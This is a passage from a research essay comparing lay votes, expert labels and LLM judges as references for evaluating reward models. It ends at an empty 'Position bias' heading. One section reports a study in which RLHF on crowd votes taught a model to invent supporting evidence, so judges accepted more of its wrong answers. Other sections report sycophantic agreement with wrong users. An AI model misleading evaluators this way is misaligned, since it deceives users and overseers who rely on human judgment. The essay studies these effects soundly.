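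The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early data from crowd workers, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena. In about half of the Arena pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the gap was justified, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14 points in both datasets.

A preference for agreeable answers is more worrying when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowd workers by 3.4. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, annotators from five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Lay people's preference for agreement therefore varies between datasets. Arena voters wrote the claims themselves and may have wanted support, while crowd workers have less at stake in someone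 else's dispute. However, the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate this cause.

### Errors that voters miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on lay preferences affects people's judgments of its answers. They took a small language model that answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers, and trained it further with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the text and three minutes per question to decide whether an answer was right.

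The judges approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, though the answers were hardly more often correct. They accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The judges earned twice as much for a correct verdict, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. However, they had only three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens, and results from a 2023 model are weak evidence of how often today's models mislead people. Still, the experiment shows that training on lay preferences can unintentionally make errors harder to see.

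If invented evidence persuades voters, a reward model trained on their votes probably also favors answers that contain it, and a test made of similar votes then overstates how good the model is.

More recent evidence is indirect. In the RSI Arena experiment, the chatbot with the best score on a 2026 mathematics competition came eighth of ten in the human vote. The voters may have been unable to check mathematics, or they may have asked about other things.

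### Inattentive voting

Chat users gain nothing by voting carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones. Of the three chatbots they followed, one rose five places in the ranking and another fell five. They could not say whether 10% was realistic, because nobody had studied how the average voter behaves.

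Huang and colleagues later checked 1,685 votes from RSI Arena, and 1,291 passed. The checks included whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. Voters did pass 100 of 102 tests in which one answer was deliberately off-topic, but a voter can pass such a test without much thought, because it catches only people who read almost nothing.

When votes are used to compare reward models, random votes do less damage than tastes the voters share, because random votes shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. Even if all 23% of the votes that failed RSI Arena's checks had been random, a 10-point gap would have shrunk only to 7.7 points. But hurried people may not choose at random. If they pick the longer answer without reading it, they add to the bias towards length. A paid worker in a hurry can also ask a chatbot to choose, in which case the label comes from an LLM.

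*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes finding careless voters by showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who picks it only half the time is probably voting at random. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 50 votes per person, far more than PPE's average of 2.6. The method could also remove attentive users, since someone who consistently likes the weaker model's brevity could choose that model half the time and look careless. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that all users prefer the stronger model equally often on average, though they suggest grouping users where this fails.

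### Carelessness and differences of taste

Disagreement alone can't identify careless annotators either. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions. The students' agreement was only slightly above chance on most criteria.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed. They obtained the individual labels, including those that the dataset's filters had removed. In 24% of pairs, annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and noted the apparent causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

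| Apparent cause | Share of sampled disagreements |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 44% |
| Format | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% |
| Unclear prompt | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% |

Arena voters write their own prompts, so they know what they meant, while paid annotators usually have to guess what the writer meant. For example, one unclear prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, and the other began to act as one. Both readings are reasonable, but only the person who wrote the prompt could say which was right.

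Only the errors category clearly suggests that annotators made mistakes, and even then they may have noticed the same error and disagreed about how much it mattered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. Their method probably overstates the role of preferences somewhat. They inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators, so a careless vote between a long and a short answer looks the same as a disagreement about verbosity.

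A better test would follow individual annotators across many pairs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Someone who picks the shorter answer in 80 of 100 pairs has a preference that a reward model could learn to predict. Someone whose choices follow no pattern may be careless, or may care about something the tester has not measured. HelpSteer2's filters remove both kinds of disagreement without distinguishing them.

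Reward models can also favour one answer in a contested pair almost as strongly as they do when annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's averaged scores. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model scored it 1.57 points higher on average. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the model still scored one of them 1.34 points higher. A chatbot trained with such scores learns to satisfy one group and ignore the other. A test that leaves out contested pairs cannot detect this problem.

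### What more votes and newer votes can fix

Collecting many votes averages out independent mistakes, as supporters of open voting argue, but it doesn't correct for a taste that most voters share. It also doesn't always make a ranking stable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top of a chatbot leaderboard. The researchers chose the most influential votes, and the leading chatbots were nearly tied. A reward model's accuracy is less sensitive, since removing any 16 of PPE's 16,038 votes would change it by no more than 0.1 percentage points. That could still change the order of two reward models whose accuracies differ by less.

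Frick and colleagues also point out that they can collect new votes at any time, to keep up with new chatbots and changing preferences. Paid annotation is harder to repeat. Nvidia, for example, had to pay for several annotators per item and at least two human reviews of each annotation. New votes are useful only if votes mean the same thing over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They looked only at chatbots that had not changed in that time.

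The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of chatbots rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new visitors were not the only cause. However, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger chatbot's share showed no trend in 2024. This is good for PPE, which uses only those votes. A benchmark that asked people whether an answer was acceptable would have become stricter each month. We don't know whether preferences have stayed as stable since August 2024. Even if they have, scores on an old and a new set would not be directly comparable, because the prompts and chatbots would differ.

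### Whether voters represent users

The best argument for Arena votes is that they come from chatbot users judging answers to their own questions. The point about their own questions is sound. Cai and Li note that users' prompts now cover subjects that hired annotators may know nothing about. But users who know best what they wanted can't necessarily tell whether an answer is true.

The first part is much less certain. Arena voters chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, so they may be more interested in AI than most users, and they may ask questions to test a chatbot instead of questions they need answered. Voting is also voluntary, so people with strong opinions or time to spare may be overrepresented. PPE's count of people and languages does not cover age, education or occupation. HelpSteer2 is geographically narrower because all its annotators lived in the United States, and Wang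 and colleagues warn that it may suit users elsewhere less well.

Frick and colleagues' check on trained chatbots doesn't settle the matter, because Arena visitors again did the judging. Developers with a popular product can also collect votes from their own users. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers during an ordinary conversation and asks which is better. This reaches people who never visit a comparison site. Careless clicks are a problem here too, and the votes represent only the users who choose to answer.

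## Labels from domain experts and how they differ from lay labels

Doctors, programmers and other experts can often spot errors that chat users miss, and developers pay far more for their labels. Whether those labels make a better reference depends on why experts and lay people disagree. Experts may know more, put in more effort, or have different tastes. If the reward model is meant to reflect users' preferences, only the extra knowledge is a reason to prefer expert labels. Developers can get more effort from lay people by paying them and checking their work, and differences in taste make expert labels a worse measure of what users prefer.

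### Specialist annotators in HelpSteer3

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected labels on 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The annotators had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use LLMs. The requirements for becoming an annotator differed between the four parts of the dataset.

| Part | Pairs | Requirement | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of labels |
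|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialism | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work as a software engineer | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 | 1.70 |

Specialists in science and code agreed with one another no more than the generalists did. This is weak evidence about expertise because kappa was calculated after disagreement had been filtered out, as in HelpSteer2. The specialist and generalist parts of the dataset also contain different prompts, and no pair went to both groups, so the dataset can't show whether a chemist and a generalist would label the same chemistry answer differently.

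The multilingual part has a lower kappa, but its annotators seem to have disagreed about as much as those in the other parts. A rough calculation from the table gives an average squared disagreement of 0.83 for the multilingual part and between 0.76 and 0.90 for the others. Weighted kappa compares this average with the amount expected by chance, which is smaller when labels cluster in the middle of the scale.

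Annotators of the general, science and code parts mostly called one answer "better", while multilingual annotators more often called it only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the vendors. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three parts and may have trained them to give stronger verdicts, while a company called Translated supplied the multilingual annotators. The researchers also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, since they came from ChatGPT conversations before April 2023, when people made simpler requests of weaker models.

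Neither explanation is enough alone. HelpSteer2's labels also cluster in the middle, although Scale AI managed that project too. The code prompts came from the same early ChatGPT conversations as the multilingual ones, yet their labels are spread out. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or the vendor and the prompts may both have mattered. Either way, a "slightly better" from a fluent Korean speaker and a "better" from a software engineer may differ for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. This difference doesn't affect a test that counts only winners, but a reward model trained on preference strength would learn it.

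### Instructions for experts in Multimodal RewardBench

Instructions can also change expert labels. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images. They worked with the data company Surge AI to recruit experts in mathematics and in each of 30 college subjects, as well as annotators for general prompts, at $250 an hour. These annotators labelled 2,421 of the 5,211 pairs. Labels for the other pairs, which have short answers or code, come from existing answer keys.

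On general prompts, three annotators judged whether each of two answers was correct and which was better. In early trials, some objected to details that nobody could settle from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told annotators to look for major errors and omissions and to leave ambiguous points alone. The share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

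Agreement between any two annotators rose from 74% to about 83%, counting the one pair that still agrees when three annotators split on a yes-or-no question. If their errors were independent, the chance of a single annotator being right rose from about 85% to 91%. But the annotators did not learn anything new about the subject. The new instructions changed the question so that an answer with a small mistake could count as correct, and some of the gain is agreement about what the benchmark's makers wanted.

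The experts' knowledge is easier to see in the mathematics and college-level questions. An answer key gave the final result, so the experts checked the reasoning in answers that had reached it. They found flaws in about 40% of these answers, and the researchers removed the pairs containing them. A script that compares only final results would have marked the flawed answers correct.

Lay people did not judge the same pairs as the experts in either Nvidia's dataset or this benchmark. Researchers in medicine, emotional support and fiction have compared expert and lay judgments, though often using ratings of single texts rather than pairs.

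### Medical answers

Lay people have an obvious disadvantage in medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took patients' questions from a telemedicine site and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Four physicians rated the answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people then judged a mixture of these answers and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them.

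Lay participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. The AI answers were about as long as the doctors', but participants found them easier to understand, which may have led them to call more of them valid. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier for a lay reader to recognise.

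An answer counted as "inaccurate" if most of the physicians said "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it was accurate, so some "inaccurate" answers were only doubtful. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate answers from AI and doctors without naming the source, the two kinds scored about the same. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower. The two rounds used different people, so the comparison is not exact, but prejudice against AI may have produced some of the "inaccurate" labels. Experts who label preference pairs should not know which model or person wrote each answer.

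A smaller study gives weaker evidence that lay people and clinicians differ. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, asked six clinicians to rate the quality of replies to patients and 30 lay people to rate how satisfied they were with them. Lay people were most satisfied with the AI's replies about cardiology, while clinicians rated those about endocrinology highest. But the lay scores were 4.09 out of 5 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error, and the two groups answered different questions.

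Experts and lay raters agree on some qualities, such as empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, found that AI replies usually matched or beat physicians' replies in expressed empathy, whether the raters were patients, clinicians or third parties. The pooled advantage was about one standard deviation. Developers probably don't need physicians to label which of two replies sounds kinder.

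### Emotional support

Warmth is easy to notice in a supportive reply, but other features are harder. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts and a group of crowd workers rate the same 200 conversations, in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The ratings covered 21 measures, such as whether the helper encouraged the other person to say more.

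The median weighted kappa was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between experts and crowd workers. Crowd workers gave higher ratings on 18 of the 21 measures. This difference lowers kappa, but it would matter less in a preference pair, because a rater who adds a point to both answers still prefers the same one.

Generosity explains only part of the difference. If crowd workers were simply less careful than experts, they should differ from the experts mainly on the measures the experts found hard. There was little sign of that pattern, as the correlation between the two sets of kappas was 0.17. The crowd workers may have understood some of the measures differently. Kumar and colleagues point to a lack of skill, but also to evidence that crowd workers on small tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. Their design can't separate this lack of effort from a lack of skill.

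Low agreement of this kind also occurs outside empathy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers with the original human coders of texts from 14 papers. Agreement between the two groups averaged 0.199 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, came closer to isolating the effect of knowledge, because they told lay raters what to look for. They studied AI replies to Reddit posts about personal troubles. One behaviour they examined was endorsement, which means agreeing with the poster's account of events or moral judgement of other people. For example, if someone writes that their sister ruined the wedding on purpose, a reply can comfort them without agreeing that she meant to.

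Two raters with clinical training, working independently, both marked the same 30 instances of such behaviour. A majority of lay raters, using an adapted version of the same checklist, marked 18 of them (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could be between 42% and 75%. The 60% figure may also overstate how well lay raters detect such behaviour, because the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement (kappa = 0.40) and the 30 cases they both marked were probably the more obvious ones.

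Lay raters also found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). In a much larger set of replies, LLM judges had found more endorsement in the friend's style. The lay raters' scores seem to reflect mostly a gap in knowledge, but a person can notice endorsement and still want it. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

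### Literary fiction

Experts and lay readers judge fiction differently, even when there is no factual error to find. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Language models did the same, first from a prompt with examples and later after fine-tuning on each author's complete works. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

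The study reports odds ratios, which convert to these shares of comparisons won by the AI on writing quality:

| AI excerpts | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI | Kappa among writers | Kappa among general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

On the prompted excerpts, the writers more often preferred the human text, while general readers more often preferred the other text. A reward model that always chose the human text would be about 73% accurate against single labels from the writers and 43% accurate against single labels from general readers.

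*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases, a larger share than the table implies. If three independent readers each pick the human text 73.5% of the time, their majority picks it almost exactly 82.7% of the time. Giving each pair a single majority label makes the experts' taste look more uniform.

Differences in effort explain little of the gap between general readers and experts. The general readers had a slight but real preference for the AI's prose, although they agreed with one another barely more than chance, which could be a sign of careless reading. If they had chosen at random, as careless readers do, the AI's share would have been near 50%.

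The reasons judges gave suggest that experts and lay readers differ in taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges praised flow and clarity, often writing that a text was easier to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of characters. Some of this difference depends on knowledge, since readers find a phrase stale only after meeting it many times, and clichés accounted for part of the expert writers' dislike of prompted AI text. But taste also seems to matter, because a reader can know that a phrase is common and still not mind it.

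The writers' labels might also reflect loyalty to a style they had all learned in similar programmes and used in the human excerpts. But after fine-tuning, the writers preferred the AI's writing to their colleagues', which is evidence against a strong version of this explanation. Expert and lay labels also moved closer together after fine-tuning, so the size of the gap depends partly on which models wrote the answers, and a gap measured on old models may not hold for new ones.

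### Where expert labels fail

Experts often disagree with one another. In the empathy study, the experts' kappa ranged from 0.84 on the clearest measure to 0.11 on the least clear. Agreement was high when they could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and lower when they had to infer what someone felt or intended.

Experts may not agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from research and industry who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages would fit a sample of only eight scores, so the exact figure means little, and a one-point shift may not change which of two proposals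 an expert prefers. Still, lasting differences between experts can't explain why an expert's own scores changed.

Clearer instructions might help, as they did for the image benchmark, but experts can't always say how they judge. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model imitate each expert's scores. When they added the expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background, the imitation got worse for seven of the nine experts. The experts may not follow the criteria they state, or the method may have handled the extra text badly. The study tested only one such method on one model, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

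Expert labels are also expensive. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports paying six licensed clinicians $300 an hour to compare answers to 100 patient questions. If all six spent five minutes on every question, the labels would cost $15,000, and a reward model's accuracy measured on 100 pairs would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The image benchmark has 630 pairs across 30 college subjects. If these are spread evenly, each subject has 21 pairs and a standard error of around nine points, so a developer can't use the benchmark to determine whether a reward model is better at accounting than at biology.

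Expert labels may cost no more overall than lay labels where lay readers hardly agree, provided that the developer wants the experts' view. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $7.50 for each comparison of quality and general readers about $15 an hour. Kappa was 0.41 among writers and 0.08 among general readers. The number of pairs needed to tell two reward models apart is roughly inversely proportional to kappa, so one writer's label is worth about five lay labels, each measured against the shared view of its own group. At six minutes a pair, five lay labels also cost $7.50.

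Even in medicine, experts do not always rate the answer they prefer as safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians chose the better of two AI answers and also rated both for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. In 39 to 46% of comparisons, depending on the safety criterion, the chosen answer was rated no higher than the rejected one on that criterion.

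This figure includes ties, where both answers are equally safe and a clinician has to choose on other grounds, so it doesn't mean that clinicians preferred the more dangerous answer in four cases out of ten. But Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness explained the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Unlike completeness, length by itself doesn't matter in medical advice. Clinicians who can see an error may still choose the answer that reads better. A developer who wants a reference for safety should ask experts to rate safety directly, because their judgments of which answer is better overall mix safety with other qualities.

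### Whether experts choose what informed users would want

The main argument for expert labels is that they show what users would choose if they were well informed. A user who wants to get rid of a headache may pick the wrong answer because they lack a fact that an expert knows. But the argument holds only if experts otherwise weigh the answers as users would. A doctor who cares more about liability than a patient does, or who finds plain language unprofessional, may prefer a different answer from the one the patient would choose with the same knowledge.

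A direct test would be to give lay people the missing facts and see whether their choices move towards the experts'. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) ran a similar test with 200 adults on a campus in Bangalore. They chose three complaints for which treatment in India often departs from medical guidelines: colds treated with antibiotics, diarrhoea in small children treated with drugs that stop it, and tension headaches treated with injections. They worked with two local physicians to write chatbot conversations that reached the same diagnosis but recommended different treatments.

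Most of the first 100 participants preferred the customary treatment to the guideline treatment. For the other 100, the chatbot introduced the guideline treatment with a short explanation, for example that antibiotics are for bacterial infections and not for the common cold. Preferences shifted towards the guideline treatment among people with and without a university degree.

This supports the argument for factual questions. People who wanted antibiotics for a cold presumably wanted to get well, and they changed their minds on hearing that antibiotics wouldn't help. The person taking lisinopril in the earlier example would probably also stop preferring the confident answer after learning that ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril.

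One reservation is that the experiment had no false explanation as a control, so it can't show how much of the shift came from being informed and how much from being persuaded. Wen and colleagues showed that a model can win people over with invented evidence, and a made-up reason to take antibiotics might have moved the participants just as far. Another reservation is that guidelines discourage antibiotics partly to protect other people, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. A patient could know this and still want the pills just in case, and a physician's label would then represent the interests of public health rather than the informed patient's preference.

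The informed-preference argument is much weaker for style, because it is hard to name a fact that general readers lack when they prefer the smoother of two stories. Years in a writing programme teach facts about prose, but they also change what a person enjoys, so the person's later choices don't show what they would have chosen with more information and their old tastes. Both groups in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study wrote short explanations of their choices, which could be used to test the argument. Researchers could show the writers' explanations to some new general readers before they vote, and show others an equally fluent case for the opposite choice. If only the writers' reasons changed votes, the argument would have some support in fiction too. Until there is such evidence, a developer who serves general readers has little reason to train towards the writers' taste, although one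 who builds a tool for novelists does have a reason to.

Judging emotional support involves both facts and values. Clinicians are better placed than lay raters to answer the factual question of whether agreeing with an angry person's account prolongs the anger, though Chi and colleagues measured only the replies, not how anyone felt afterwards. It is largely up to the person seeking support whether they would rather be comforted or challenged. A benchmark could separate these questions by asking clinicians which replies endorse a doubtful claim, then telling users the answer and asking which reply they would still want.

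## Labels from LLM judges and how they differ from human labels

A large language model can label thousands of preference pairs for a small fraction of what experts or even crowd workers charge. On many tasks, its labels now match a person's about as often as two people's labels match each other. This level of agreement is not enough for it to replace a person, because the quality of a reference also depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong and whether a reward model would get the same ones wrong.

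### How an LLM judge makes a label

An LLM judge's prompt usually contains a question, two answers and an instruction to name the better answer or declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this pairwise comparison and describes two other formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores each answer separately and the higher score wins. Twenty answers to one question form 190 pairs but need only 20 scores, though answers of similar quality often tie. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a solution to the question.

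Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect an LLM judge's labels. One widely used prompt, from the benchmark Arena-Hard, has the judge write its own answer before it compares the other two. Frick and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 picked the correct mathematics answer in 86% of pairs with this prompt, but in only 63% with a prompt from another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena votes, which depend less on solving problems, was only two points higher with the Arena-Hard prompt than with the AlpacaEval one.

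A rubric gives the judge more guidance. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write tasks in law and finance, with 10 to 30 criteria each. Every criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, and the judge only marks whether an answer meets it. An answer that meets criteria worth 8, 5 and −4 gets 9 points. Comparing the totals of two answers gives a preference label, which partly reflects the experts' judgment because they chose the criteria and weights.

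Most careful set-ups run each pairwise comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. Some take the majority vote of several judges. Others keep only the items on which all judges agree, as RewardBench 2 did with two LLMs for its factual questions.

### Agreement with chat users and preference data

A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues made LLM judges popular. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with these people on 85% of comparisons, and they agreed with one another on 81%. With ties counted as a third verdict, the figures were 66% and 63%. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them.

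Agreement figures that exclude ties make judges look better than they are. If a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, the researchers counted that as a tie, so these figures exclude those pairs too. That left only 63% of the Arena comparisons for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model that was far less consistent. Claude-v1 still agreed with voters on 84% of its remaining comparisons. A judge that is inconsistent on difficult pairs therefore looks almost as good as one that decides them.

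The chatbots of 2023 also differed greatly in quality, which made many pairs easy to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. The PPE benchmark uses only strong, popular chatbots, and agreement there is much lower even though the judges are newer. GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the untied Arena votes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, while the best group of judges voting together matched 68.6%. The last figure may not be far below the ceiling for single votes, which is about 75% by the earlier estimate.

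A much larger comparison from September 2026 gives a similar figure. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 LLM judges on 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets, whose labels come from people, other AI systems or benchmark criteria. On average, the judges agreed with these labels 66.5% of the time and with one another 74% of the time.

LLM judges may agree with each other more often than with the reference labels because they share preferences that the labels don't reflect, but noisy labels would produce the same pattern. If the judges' errors were independent, 74% agreement between judges would imply that each judge is right about 85% of the time. Such judges would agree with the reference on 66.5% of pairs if the reference labels were right about 74% of the time, which is plausible for single votes by untrained people. We therefore can't tell from these two averages alone whether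 the gap comes from the judges or the labels.

### Agreement with experts

PRBench offers one of the better comparisons with experts because two experts and several LLM judges graded the same answers. They marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion on 101 tasks. The average kappa between judge and expert was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. By macro F1, the experts agreed slightly more with each other (0.813) than with the best judge (0.802). The best judges therefore seem to agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

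LLM judges agree less with humans when the judgments are less structured. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared GPT-4 with professionals in dietetics and mental health, who rely on clinical judgment as well as facts. According to *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), the comparison used 25 questions and found only moderate agreement.

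Newer models do well when they have something definite to check. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether chatbots had recalled the right facts and matched graduate annotators on 90 to 93% of labels (kappa 0.82 to 0.88). Other recent studies also report how well people agreed with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used LLM judges to assess scientific laws proposed by AI, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used one to find undesirable behaviour in chatbot replies, and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to assess suggested user interface improvements. For *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), three meteorologists and an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked 100 claims from weather reports.

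| What the judge assessed | Kappa, judge with people | Kappa, people with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of proposed scientific laws | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Undesirable behaviour in replies | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Law and finance criteria (PRBench) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Suggestions for user interfaces | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Claims in weather reports | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.31 |

Kappa depends partly on how common each label is, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, judges mostly agree with people where people agree with one another. In the last row, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the meteorologists about as well as they agreed with one another, which could be called "human-level agreement". But the meteorologists barely agreed, so neither the model nor a single meteorologist would be a reliable reference for these claims.

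None of the studies in the table used preference pairs. On PPE's pairs, the highest agreement, 68.6%, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37, so a judge that checks facts reliably may still be poor at predicting which answer a user will choose.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found that a single judge's agreement with human labels can vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on pairs that test which answer follows an instruction, but below zero on some ratings of whether conversations were safe. Where people had given graded scores, all 11 models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The two groups rated different datasets, so the tasks may explain some of this difference. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and LLMs both rely on surface features, but call this speculative.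 If they are right, LLM judges could agree with crowd workers partly because both make the same mistakes.

### Why equal agreement does not make a judge interchangeable

An LLM judge can agree with humans on nearly every item and still fail to detect any errors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an LLM judge and the researchers checked whether each of 105 AI responses contained a faithful description, and they agreed on 102. But the judge had called every response faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers found inaccurate, and its kappa was zero.

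Kappa detects that case because the judge gave only one label, but it does not detect systematic errors in general. Suppose that on 15% of a benchmark's pairs the better answer is the shorter one, and that an LLM judge always picks the longer answer on these pairs and the better answer on all others. Human annotators are also wrong 15% of the time, but at random. Two humans then agree on 74.5% of pairs, as do the judge and a human, and the kappas are also equal.

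Two reward models show the difference. One is always right, and the other has exactly the judge's weakness for length.

| | Accuracy against one human's labels | Accuracy against the LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reward model | 85% | 85% |
| Reward model that shares the judge's bias | 74.5% | 100% |

The human labels rank the reward models correctly and the judge's labels reverse the ranking, even though the judge passed the agreement test. This is an extreme case of the shared errors discussed earlier. Running the same judge three times would not help, because it would repeat its mistakes and still be right on only 85% of pairs, while a majority vote of three humans would be right on about 94%.

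Real judges do err in one direction. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with the majority vote of human annotators on 30 questions. They differed on completeness in seven cases, and Gemini was stricter in all seven. If the direction were random, all seven would fall on the same side less than 2% of the time. In the weather study, judges differed in harshness on the same 100 claims. With a supported claim counted as 1 and a refuted one as −1, GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts averaged 0.05 and Gemma's averaged 0.57.

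An LLM judge that is too strict or too lenient can be partly corrected. In the study of user interfaces, GPT-5.4 at first approved 43% of the suggestions that people had rejected. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. Strictness, like the generosity of crowd workers, matters less for preference pairs. Errors matter for pairs when they affect one kind of answer more than another, such as short answers or answers with an unusual format.

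Many studies compare the judge with the majority vote of several people but compare people with each other one at a time. This favors the judge, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's label. Suppose three people and a judge are each right 85% of the time and all err independently. Any two of the people agree on 74.5% of items, while the judge agrees with the majority on 81%, so the judge appears better than the people although it is equally accurate. The drug discovery study notes this asymmetry in its own results. In the study of user interfaces, GPT-5.5 reached 0.59 against the majority and the experts reached 0.72 with one another, so the true gap is probably larger.

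### Position bias

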